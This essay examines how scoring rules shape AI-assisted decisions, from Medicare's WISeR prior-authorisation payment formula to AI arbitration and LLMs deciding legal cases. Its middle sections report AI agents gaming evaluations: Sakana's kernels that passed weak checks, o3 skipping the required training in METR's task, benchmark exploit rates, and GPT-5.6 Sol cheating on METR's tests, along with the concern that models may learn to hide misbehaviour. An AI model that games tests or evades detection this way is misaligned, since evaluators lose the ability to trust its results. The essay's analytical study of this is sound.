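Here *B* is the *regional benchmark*, the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area when a doctor gave this treatment, excluding the patient's share. The discount *d* is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare's contractors rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. It stops the vendor from earning money on savings Medicare was already making. The vendor gets 25 percent of what remains, multiplied by *q*, which depends on its quality score. When the vendor reviews a bill after treatment, the amount it refuses to pay replaces the benchmark.

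CMS calculates the *Aggregate Quality Score* each quarter by dividing the points a vendor earned on all quality measures by the points available. The results for a $1,000 treatment with a 10 percent discount are as follows.

| Aggregate Quality Score | Multiplier | Payment per denial | Denials needed to earn $225,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | 100% | $225.00 | 1,000 |
| 60–84 | 95% | $213.75 | 1,053 |
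| Below 60 | 90% | $202.50 | 1,112 |

A vendor with the worst quality score can therefore make up the loss with about 11 percent more payable denials, and it earns nothing for approvals.

The quality factor never falls below 0.9, so a vendor that earned no quality points would still collect 90 percent of the full amount and could make up the difference with extra denials. Multiplying by quality would normally protect patients better than adding it to the other measures, because a factor near zero would wipe out the payment, but the 0.9 floor prevents that.

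The bands also create a threshold effect. A vendor with 10,000 of these denials in a quarter loses $112,500 by dropping from 85 to 84, but loses nothing more by dropping further to 60. Dropping from 59 to zero also makes no difference to its payment.

Accuracy and timeliness count toward the same score, so a vendor can offset mistakes by answering quickly. CMS sets the points for each measure in a separate document, the WISeR Data Reporting Guide. If accuracy and timeliness each carried half the points, a vendor that met every deadline would need only 70 percent on accuracy to score 85 and receive full payment, and only 20 percent to score 60 and stay in the middle band.

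CMS can also pay a vendor half of its projected earnings in advance, soon after the quarter ends. It doesn't adjust the advance for quality because it doesn't yet have the data, but it corrects the total later.

The formula counts the whole cost of a refused treatment as savings, but a patient in pain may need other care instead. If Medicare refuses a $1,000 injection and the patient then gets $800 of other care, Medicare pays $800 for that care and $225 to the vendor, whose payment is not reduced to account for it. The total is $25 more than the injection would have cost.

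### When a wrong denial still pays

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the rules discourage wrongful denials. If the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal, the vendor gets no payment, and CMS takes back any money it has already paid. The vendor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor asks, and must pay for any further reviews itself, so it has a reason to get the first decision right.

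How strong that reason is depends on the price of the treatment. Suppose a wrongful denial has a probability *r* of reversal, and the vendor expects to spend *k* on further reviews. Compared with approving the request, and leaving audits aside, the vendor gains

$$P(1 - r) - k$$

If *k* is $45 and a denial is worth $225, the vendor profits from wrongful denials unless at least 80 percent of them are reversed. For a $200 treatment, the vendor is paid only $45, so a wrongful denial can never be profitable. For a $10,000 treatment, it is paid $2,250 and profits unless doctors overturn at least 98 percent of the wrongful denials. The $45 is illustrative, but the cost of another review surely rises much less than the price of the treatment. CMS's argument is therefore fairly good for cheap treatments but weak for expensive ones.

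A reversal also carries no automatic fine. The vendor loses its payment and has to cover the cost of the reviews, but the patient has already waited. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington, had severe back pain and could not walk at the start of the year. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, Virtix denied him a steroid injection after three weeks, and approval took another four. If his clinic resubmitted the same request, Virtix earned nothing for the denial, which saved Medicare money but did little for Edgerly.

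### The denials nobody contests

Safeguards that depend on a denial being reversed don't help when the doctor or patient gives up. A busy clinic may decide that contesting a denial isn't worth an hour on the phone, or a patient may settle for painkillers. The denial then stands and the vendor is paid. As with other appeals, the people who give up don't necessarily have the weakest claims. A patient who wants a formal appeal must also find a doctor willing to give the treatment first, even though Medicare may never pay for it.

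Vendors can also be paid for some contested denials. CMS counts a request as a resubmission only if it comes from the same doctor, for the same patient and treatment, within 120 days of the first decision. If the patient changes doctors and the new one gets an approval, that approval does not cancel the payment for the first denial. The same is true if the original doctor tries again on day 121 and succeeds.

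The 120-day limit may also allow more than one payment per patient and service, despite the promise of only one. After 120 days, a new request counts as an initial request for payment purposes, so another denial appears to meet the guide's conditions for another payment. CMS may have a further check that prevents this, and the vendors' contracts override the guide where the two differ.

Incomplete files are probably a bigger problem. A vendor may refuse a request that contains a technical error or lacks the necessary documents. Suppose a patient qualifies for an injection, but her doctor forgets to attach the notes on her earlier physical therapy. Refusing the request is the quickest way to meet the three-day deadline, and the refusal may count as accurate because the file did not show that she qualified. If the doctor never sends the notes, the vendor earns $225 for a decision that would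 pass both quality tests, and the patient goes without treatment she was entitled to.

That isn't necessarily the vendor's fault, since doctors do send poor paperwork and Medicare shouldn't pay for treatment without evidence. But a vendor that called the clinic for the missing page would spend more and usually earn less. WISeR requires vendors to explain each refusal and suggest suitable alternatives, which helps only if someone at the clinic acts on the letter.

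A vendor's records would soon show which clinics rarely resubmit denied requests. Software tuned to increase revenue could learn to deny those clinics more often, even if nobody intended it. Nobody has reported this happening in WISeR. It would be easy to test by comparing denial rates for similar patients at clinics that resubmit often and clinics that rarely do.

### Clinicians and auditors

The clinician's review and CMS's audits are the two safeguards that could catch an uncontested denial. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* quotes CMS's public position that licensed clinicians determine all recommendations for non-payment.

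Critics reply that clinicians often defer to a computer's assessment, especially when they have many cases to review. This could happen in WISeR even if the software never recommends a denial. When the software approves the easy requests, the clinician sees only those that failed its check, and she may mistake an unusual request for a suspicious one. Her employer also earns money when she denies a request.

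In Texas, Cohere approved 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis summarized by AASM, a society for sleep medicine. If both figures cover the same requests, 38 of every 100 were initially refused, and 22 of those were approved after clinician review or resubmission. More than half of the initial refusals were therefore reversed, although many of those requests may simply have lacked a document. Any mistaken refusals that nobody contested would be among the remaining 16, and the approval rate can't show how many there are.

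CMS says it will regularly audit whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, but its public description of the safeguards doesn't give the sample size or explain how files will be chosen. A random sample of all denials would be the scheme's best protection, provided the auditors were strict, because it would include denials that nobody contested. The Board of Veterans' Appeals used a random sample and still reported high accuracy because its reviewers defined errors leniently. CMS's auditors would need to check whether the patient qualified as well as whether the file was complete.

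A bad audit can lead to penalties much larger than the 10 percent cut. CMS can demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or remove the vendor from the pilot. A vendor has far more to fear from removal than from losing $22.50 on each denial. But these penalties depend on officials deciding to act, and removing a vendor would leave a state with no one to review its requests until CMS found a replacement.

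### Letting reliable doctors skip the review

CMS has added an exemption for doctors whose requests are usually approved. To qualify, a doctor must submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90 percent of them approved. Vendors may lower this standard but not raise it. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026.

An exemption spares a careful doctor the paperwork, but it also removes the vendor's chance to earn money from her requests. The vendor's own decisions determine whether she qualifies. If a doctor sends 100 requests for the $1,000 treatment, 90 are approved and all ten denials are payable, the vendor earns $2,250, or $22.50 per review. It would prefer to exempt her if each review cost $30, but at $10 it would prefer to keep reviewing her requests, and one more denial would disqualify her from the exemption.

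So the exemption works best when treatments are cheap and reviews are expensive, but automation makes reviews cheaper. CMS could remove the conflict by calculating the approval rate from a sample of cases that its own auditors decided.

### What the released records contain

Most of what outsiders know about WISeR's first months comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS in March 2026 under freedom of information law. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) is EFF's summary of the roughly 1,000 pages it published in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the 800 or more pages that followed on 27 October.

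Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* puts the approval rate of one contractor in Washington, Virtix's state, at 47 percent through 30 March.

These denial rates are high, but it is unfair to compare them, as critics often do, with those of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, whose plans approve 92 percent of requests nationally. CMS chose WISeR's 13 services because it suspected waste, whereas the national rate covers all the services for which Medicare Advantage plans require approval. Doctors in the six states were also learning new paperwork.

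Comparing the vendors would be more informative, but each works in a different state, so a difference between Virtix's and Humata's results could come from differences between doctors in Washington and Oklahoma. CMS could settle this cheaply by sending the same few hundred files to all six vendors without telling any of them what the others had decided. All six are supposed to apply Medicare's coverage rules, so large disagreements would show that some vendors were wrong or that the rules were unclear.

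The records show more clearly that answers came late. In January, two vendors missed the 72-hour limit on a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. EFF also published complaints from medical staff in Ohio. One had watched three patients cry while they waited to hear about a spinal procedure, and another reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Medicare's claims contractors generate the tracking numbers, so the vendors were not responsible for every delay.

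About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned CMS that its software was not fully built or tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Vendors earn nothing for approvals, so this plan counts against the critics' simplest argument, that a vendor will refuse whatever it can. It was also poor review, because automatic approval lets through the wasteful treatments the pilot is meant to stop.

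Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors to explain problems or submit corrective plans, and it required a plan from Virtix. CMS has therefore acted on the stronger safeguards. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, the letters dealt with late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. An agency notices these faults first because somebody complains or a report shows a missed deadline, but a wrongful denial that the doctor accepts leads to neither.

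The files EFF released also include estimates by Medicare's actuary, the official who projects what its policies will cost. HEALTH CARE un-covered quotes the actuary as warning that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible" and that patients could suffer. The warning matters because it came from inside the agency and follows directly from the payment formula. The early denial rates are consistent with this prediction but don't prove it.

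Nobody has yet shown that a vendor gamed the quality score. The denials in the September records date from the first quarter of 2026, and CMS waits at least 120 days after a quarter ends to calculate the final score and payment, so no final score could have existed before late July. The vendors knew the rules from the start and may have acted on them, but those denials could not have been a reaction to final scores. Detecting gaming would require several quarters of accuracy and timeliness scores for each vendor, reported separately, along with its denials and an independent check of a sample. If a vendor's reported accuracy rose but its accuracy in the independent check did not, that would suggest gaming.

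### Fewer treatments in the six states

A research letter published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026 gives the first estimate of WISeR's effect on care. Researchers from the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country from January to June. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent, and use of the other services fell by 19.5 percent. The researchers found no significant change for services that did not yet need approval.

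WISeR probably caused most of the fall. A national change in prices or medical practice would have affected all states, and a general decline in the six states should have reduced other services too. The comparison does not show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary.

Denials are also only part of the fall in volume. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork. Their patients don't appear in a vendor's figures or in an audit of denials, because no one submitted a request. The pilot worked as intended if those doctors had been ordering pointless injections, but giving up useful ones would lower the volume just as much.

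Delay alone could account for some of the drop. If every injection took place 27 days later than it otherwise would have, the last 27 days' worth would fall outside the six-month window, lowering the count by 15 percent even if every patient eventually got the treatment. A 35-day delay would lower the count for the other services by 19.5 percent. Delays are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because nearly every patient would have to wait that long, but doctors in several states did report waits of weeks. Figures for the second half of the year should help, because monthly volume would return to its old level if treatments were merely late and stay down if patients were going without.

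CMS would have to look at patients to find out whether they needed the care they lost. It could take a random sample of uncontested denials, have independent specialists decide each case again without seeing the original decision, and track what happened to the patients. Doing the same with some approvals would show how much waste the vendors let through. The specialists would need the full medical record, since the original request may have left out relevant information.

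### Medicare's replies and the votes in Congress

Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center that runs WISeR, said in a statement that the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, said in December 2025 that the purpose was to protect patients from treatments that "some unscrupulous doctor" wanted to use on them, not to deny care.

Oz has a point about the doctors' incentives. A surgeon who earns money from each implant is no more neutral than a vendor who earns money from refusing it, and before WISeR only the surgeon's side had much influence. But opposing financial interests don't make individual decisions accurate, and the outcome may depend on which side is willing to spend longer on paperwork. CMS could instead pay vendors a flat fee for each review and still stop wasteful treatment, though vendors might then approve everything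 to save effort. To guard against that, CMS would have to audit approvals as well as denials, which it also needs to do under the current model.

Doctors in Washington say the program has shifted a burden onto their staff. In Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, a spine specialist at the University of Washington describes "blanket denials" and patients waiting in pain. His department loses income when an injection is denied, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the released records support what he says about delays.

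In May 2026, GAO found that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before launching the pilot, which would have given lawmakers a chance to block it (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026). The finding concerns how CMS introduced the program, not how well the vendors make decisions.

Opponents have so far failed to stop the pilot. In the summer of 2026, a Democratic attempt to end it failed in a party-line Senate vote. In September, Representative Suzan DelBene of Washington, who has sponsored a bill to roll the program back, asked a committee to seek more documents from the administration. Republicans also voted down her request, according to *Trump Admin Using AI to Deny Medical Care for Seniors*.

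CMS still plans to add services. A June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possibilities. When care is this urgent, taking back the vendor's payment after a successful appeal would help the patient even less, because by then it may be too late for them to benefit from the treatment.

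## AI agents scored on correct results and on speed or cost

Medicare's vendors may or may not tune their software to the WISeR payment formula. In code optimization, developers openly tune AI systems to raise a score that combines correctness and speed, and outsiders can check the scores by rerunning the resulting programs.

### Programs that were fast because they did less

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to rewrite *kernels*, the small programs that do machine learning arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana AI said the system beat PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, on about 75 percent of operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's headline claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster.

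A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels, and the system turned out to have found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana apologized and said it was revising its results, in a statement that now appears above the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

The revised paper by Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, came out in September and reported results on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. The system's kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the originals. Excluding the tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49. The February figures came from a different run, so 1.49 doesn't directly correct them, but the drop shows how much a weak check can inflate a result.

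Some of the fake speed-ups were 50 to 120 times, and a few numbers that large can raise the average a lot. If 97 out of 100 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as before and three fakes appear to be 55 times as fast, the average speed-up is 3.1, although the median is still 1.5.

KernelBench counts a kernel's speed only if the kernel gives the same answers as the original, within a small tolerance. The rule looks sensible, but this quality floor failed here because the check was too easy to pass. KernelBench tested each kernel on a single input configuration, and some tasks had outputs that barely varied, so a program could skip much of the work and still pass.

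The search then made the problem worse, because Lange and colleagues' system shows the language models up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asks for a better one. A fake that passes is likely to be the fastest, so it is presented as the best example to imitate. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports the same pattern with other models, where an agent that had gamed one attempt tended to reuse the trick in later ones.

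In that study, the researchers also estimated the shortest time in which the chip could physically do the work, and rejected any kernel that appeared to beat this limit by more than 10 percent, whatever its answers. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's makers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, likewise advises readers to ask whether a claimed speed-up makes sense.

### Skipping the task

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported similar behavior in 2025. In one of its tasks, a model must speed up a script that trains another model, while keeping the trained result nearly the same. The score depends only on how long the script takes. A model can therefore score very well by skipping the training and supplying a finished result.

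*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says METR found that models gamed this task almost 100 percent of the time. The post's author ran it ten times with OpenAI's o3 model, and a second language model judged that o3 had gamed the task in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model made no difference. Adding that any cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three in ten, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce even in so small a sample. But when the author rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to gaming it.

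The general name for this is *reward hacking*, which means an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. How often it happens depends heavily on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judged 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid work lowered that rate by only 6.2 points, so the disqualification warning may not work as well on other tasks.

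In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A success rate alone doesn't show this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates, 86.2 and 87.9 percent, but o3 used an exploit 11.8 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling such figures into one rate because the tasks, prompts and definitions differ. A comparison within one study is safer. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* let agents improve code against public tests and then scored the code on hidden ones. On the kernel tasks, 73.8 percent of the optimizations raised the public score without raising the hidden one, compared with 46.8 percent on a set of algorithm problems. The share rose from 26.4 percent after 10 optimization steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

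Not all of this is cheating, since code can fit the public tests too closely without any trick. The same doubt applies to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents visible tests of single features and kept back tests that combine them. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did 43 to 48 points worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. But weaker models had larger gaps, which one would also expect if combining features is simply harder. At least one case was clearly cheating, a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

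Optimizing against a score doesn't always make gaming more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) repeatedly rewrote the software around a model, keeping the versions with the best numeric grade. The later versions reward hacked less on kernel tasks, which weren't used in the selection. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the improvement, and they tested only 38 combinations of kernel and training context. Perhaps the grade was hard to game, so selection favored honest methods.

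### When a short wrong answer beats a long right one

A kernel's speed belongs to the finished program. An AI system that decides cases spends most of its time producing text before it answers. This text consists of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each one costs time and money. Developers can discourage long answers by training the model with a *length penalty*:

$$R = c - \lambda T$$

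Here *R* is the reward for an answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *T* is the answer's length in thousands of tokens, and λ is the weight on length. This is a weighted sum like the ones in earlier sections, except that it subtracts one of the measures.

Suppose a model can reach the right answer in 8,000 tokens or a wrong one in 1,000. With a penalty of λ per 1,000 tokens, the right answer scores 1 − 8λ and the wrong one scores −λ. The wrong answer scores higher when λ is above 1/7, or about 0.143. At λ = 0.15, the right answer scores −0.20 and the wrong one scores −0.15.

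Few developers would choose a weight that high, but accuracy suffers well before that point. Training favors whichever way of working earns more on average. If careful work in 8,000 tokens is right 90 percent of the time and quick work in 1,000 tokens is right 75 percent of the time, quick work earns more once

$$\lambda > \frac{0.90 - 0.75}{8 - 1} \approx 0.021$$

That weight is about a seventh of the weight at which a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. A developer who checked only that right answers always score higher than wrong ones would miss the problem.

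One remedy is to apply the penalty only to correct answers, so that *R* = *c*(1 − λ*T*). A wrong answer then scores zero however short it is, and a correct one scores more than zero as long as λ*T* stays below 1. The benefit depends on the difficulty of the question.

| | Right after 1,000 tokens | Right after 8,000 tokens | Quick work wins above λ =, penalty on all answers | Quick work wins above λ =, penalty on correct answers only |
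|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 75% | 90% | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| Hard question | 10% | 20% | 0.014 | 0.067 |

The remedy barely changes the result for routine questions, because most answers are right and the penalty still applies to them. For hard questions, it lets a developer safely use a weight almost five times as large. But it no longer penalizes wrong answers for their length, so the score doesn't reward the model for stopping early on a question it can't solve.

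A fixed penalty per token also makes no allowance for the length of a case file. With λ at 0.01 on all answers, reading another 30,000 tokens of medical records lowers the score by 0.30, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 30 percentage points. The claimants with the longest histories would get the most superficial reading. Measuring each answer against the usual length for its type of case would reduce this bias, as Spain's points did for judges, but claimants whose files are long for their type of case would still be at a disadvantage.

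Length penalties are attractive because much of the text a model generates may be unnecessary. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models at lower and higher reasoning-effort settings. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which suggests developers could often cut tokens without losing accuracy. But the researchers changed a setting on finished models, which isn't the same as training a model to be brief, and runs using more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of nine benchmarks. An agency considering a model trained to be brief should compare it with the original on the same cases and report easy and hard cases separately, since an average can hide a loss of accuracy on the hard ones.

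### Accuracy and cost on separate axes

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots accuracy against cost, rather than combining them, for nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on visual puzzles, also publishes each system's score beside its cost per task.

A reader can then find the *Pareto frontier*, which includes a system only if every more accurate system costs more and every cheaper one is less accurate. In one of the leaderboard's web browsing tests, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent cost $1,577 and a GPT-5 agent cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

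The same idea applies to the adjudicator who has 40 hours and can decide either 20 cases with 90 percent correct or 40 cases with 75 percent correct. Both options are on the frontier, because the first is more accurate and the second produces more decisions. Deciding 40 cases with 40 percent correct is not on the frontier, because the 75 percent option produces as many decisions and more of them are right. The additive score rated the 40 percent option as highly as the 90 percent option, whereas the frontier excludes it without anyone having to choose weights.

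However, it doesn't rank the two remaining options, and it has no minimum standard. The cheapest system is always on the frontier, however often it is wrong. A program that denied every claim without opening the file would be on the frontier because it would cost almost nothing. An agency would still need to set a minimum standard for quality.

Drawing straight lines between systems on these plots also suits software better than people. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an early argument for reporting cost beside accuracy, does this for systems on the frontier, on the grounds that a user can always reach a point in between by randomly sending some tasks to one system and the rest to the other. That is fine for bug reports, but in a benefits agency it would mean choosing at random which claimants get the more accurate decision-maker.

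Frontiers can also look more precise than they are. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard's records for seven benchmarks and compared each system on the frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the data were not enough to show that the more expensive system was really more accurate.

On the main benchmark, which has 48 software repairs, the top run cost $170.78 and another cost $34.16. The cheaper run solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points, but that could have been chance. With so few tasks, the standard test can't count a difference as real unless the systems differ on at least six of them, and six is enough only if all six favor the same system. The two may still differ in quality, but 48 tasks are too few to tell. An agency comparing vendors on a few dozen files would have the same problem.

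The cost figures also need checking. One published cost was $489.29, while Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76 from the records. The two calculations differed in how they treated text that the model had already processed and could reuse at a lower price. Kapoor and colleagues plot cost but can't yet report how long agents take, because they run many at once and the resulting delays would make the times misleading.

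### Three estimates from the same runs

METR measures AI models by their *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

In results published in June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. Its estimate for the model depends on how it counts the runs that involved cheating.

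| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same runs can produce very different time horizons depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so these tasks could be beyond the horizon, at it or well within it.

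Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. In this case, excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

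A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would think GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and would not know that a different rule gives a figure at least 24 times as high. The UK Home Office made a similar choice when it counted withdrawn asylum claims as outcomes. In both cases, reporting the disputed category separately would let readers apply their own rule.

METR says it might become more worried if it saw much less misbehavior, such as cheating, in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

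### How far code resembles a claim

AI systems that fix software and AI systems that decide disability claims both work through long documents and cost more the longer they work. Both can also pass visible checks without doing the whole job. SpecBench's visible tests cover one feature at a time, just as a checklist for written reasons covers one item at a time, and neither tests whether the parts fit together.

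But code is much easier to check than a disability decision. Anyone can run a kernel on new inputs and compare the results with the original program's, which is how researchers found Sakana's fakes. A disability claim has no original to compare against, so the best available check is a second decision by someone else, and the Social Security re-decisions showed that two people can read the same file differently. Gaming could therefore go unnoticed for years in adjudication, even though it took only days to expose in code.

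Guessing also works better when the answer is yes or no. If 70 percent of the claims in some category should be denied, a model that denies them all is right 70 percent of the time without reading anything. Suppose careful reading takes 7,000 more tokens and raises its accuracy to 90 percent. If a length penalty applies to all answers, guessing scores better once λ, the penalty per 1,000 tokens, exceeds 0.2/7, or about 0.029. For a software repair that a hasty attempt gets right 10 percent of the time and a careful one 90 percent, with the same difference in tokens, the limit is about 0.114. A penalty that works well for code could therefore lead a model to guess when it decides claims.

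Some of the coding shortcuts would be harder to use in an agency. Many relied on access to the test itself, and an agency can keep the system from accessing its reviewers and their results. But a model can skip part of a file without such access, and if a second language model grades its written reasons, the first model may learn to write what that grader scores highly.

Mistakes also differ more in their consequences than a coding score shows. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web browsing tests give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. The equivalent in adjudication would be giving zero both to a system that passes a difficult claim to a human and to one that wrongly denies it.

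## Grading the reasons that an AI decision-maker gives

Researchers tested Sakana's kernels by running them on new inputs. Nobody can test a legal decision that way, so a reviewer depends much more on the written reasons. But language models can write fluent reasons for almost any outcome. In one kind of construction dispute, the parties can already choose to have a language model draft the decision.

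### From filings to a draft award

In *arbitration*, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an *award*, is binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched its AI Arbitrator in late 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Both parties must opt in.

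National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes how a case proceeds. The party making the claim uploads its exhibits and legal authorities, and the system writes descriptions of them that the party can edit. The other party then responds. After a check for conflicts of interest, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party may object. The system writes a summary of the case, and both parties check it and comment. The arbitrator reads the summary and comments, and confirms how the system should structure its legal analysis. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

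According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the draft cites the record, so the arbitrator can look up the evidence behind each statement. But the parties see neither the draft nor the system's analysis of the key issues, according to the AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*. Unlike asylum applicants in the UK, a builder can correct an error in the summary, such as a wrong delivery date. But he can't tell whether the arbitrator worked through the reasoning in the final award or just accepted it.

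The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. They trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback through repeated rounds of testing. This is a sensible way to find bad reasoning, but the AAA's product page doesn't include a score from these tests, an accuracy rate, or the share of drafts that arbitrators changed.

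Training the system on old awards also teaches it the arbitrators' mistakes. Omer Er, a construction lawyer interviewed for *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, warns that this could entrench past biases and suppress new legal arguments. He wants the human arbitrator to be an active editor rather than a "passive endorser".

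The published results are about time and money. The AAA reports that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less, but it doesn't say how many cases this covers. The time saving is well below the AAA's projection. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the AAA expected an award in 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40 to 50 percent.

A revision rate would be useful but hard to interpret. If arbitrators changed only 5 percent of drafts, the drafts might be very good or the arbitrators might be skimming them. The AAA could find out by planting an error in some test drafts and counting how many arbitrators catch it. It could also ask some arbitrators to write a provisional result before they open the draft.

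The AAA has since announced a Resolution Simulator, which predicts how an arbitrator might decide a case. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) says that the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator and that parties can use it to test their submissions. A builder could use it to identify and drop a hopeless claim, but he could also reword a weak claim until the simulator predicts that he will win, then file that version with the system that will draft the award. Coding agents raised their scores on visible tests in much the same way.

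### Judges and models decide the same case

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested how language models decide cases that other researchers had already given to federal judges. Eric Posner is not the judge who rejected the Social Security judges' suit.

The first case was an appeal from a war crimes conviction. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used it to repeat, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The four resulting versions of the case let researchers measure each factor's effect separately. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, while the judges had been influenced by sympathy but not by precedent.

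Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the language model Claude and edited by the two researchers.

The second, more ordinary case asked judges to decide which state's law applies after a car accident. Wyoming courts use a firm rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in this case was the state where both parties lived. The experiment varied which state's court heard the case, where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions. In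 the original study, 61 federal judges each decided one version.

In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave these versions to GPT-5 and several other models. The Czech magazine Computertrends lists the results in its article *AI jako soudce*.

| Decision-maker | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
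| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

With 61 judges, chance could move their figure by about 13 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between them and GPT-5. The scores of 50 percent are harder to interpret, because a model could get about half of the versions right either by guessing or by always choosing the law of the place of the accident. That rule gives the right answer in every Wyoming case and the wrong one in every South Dakota case.

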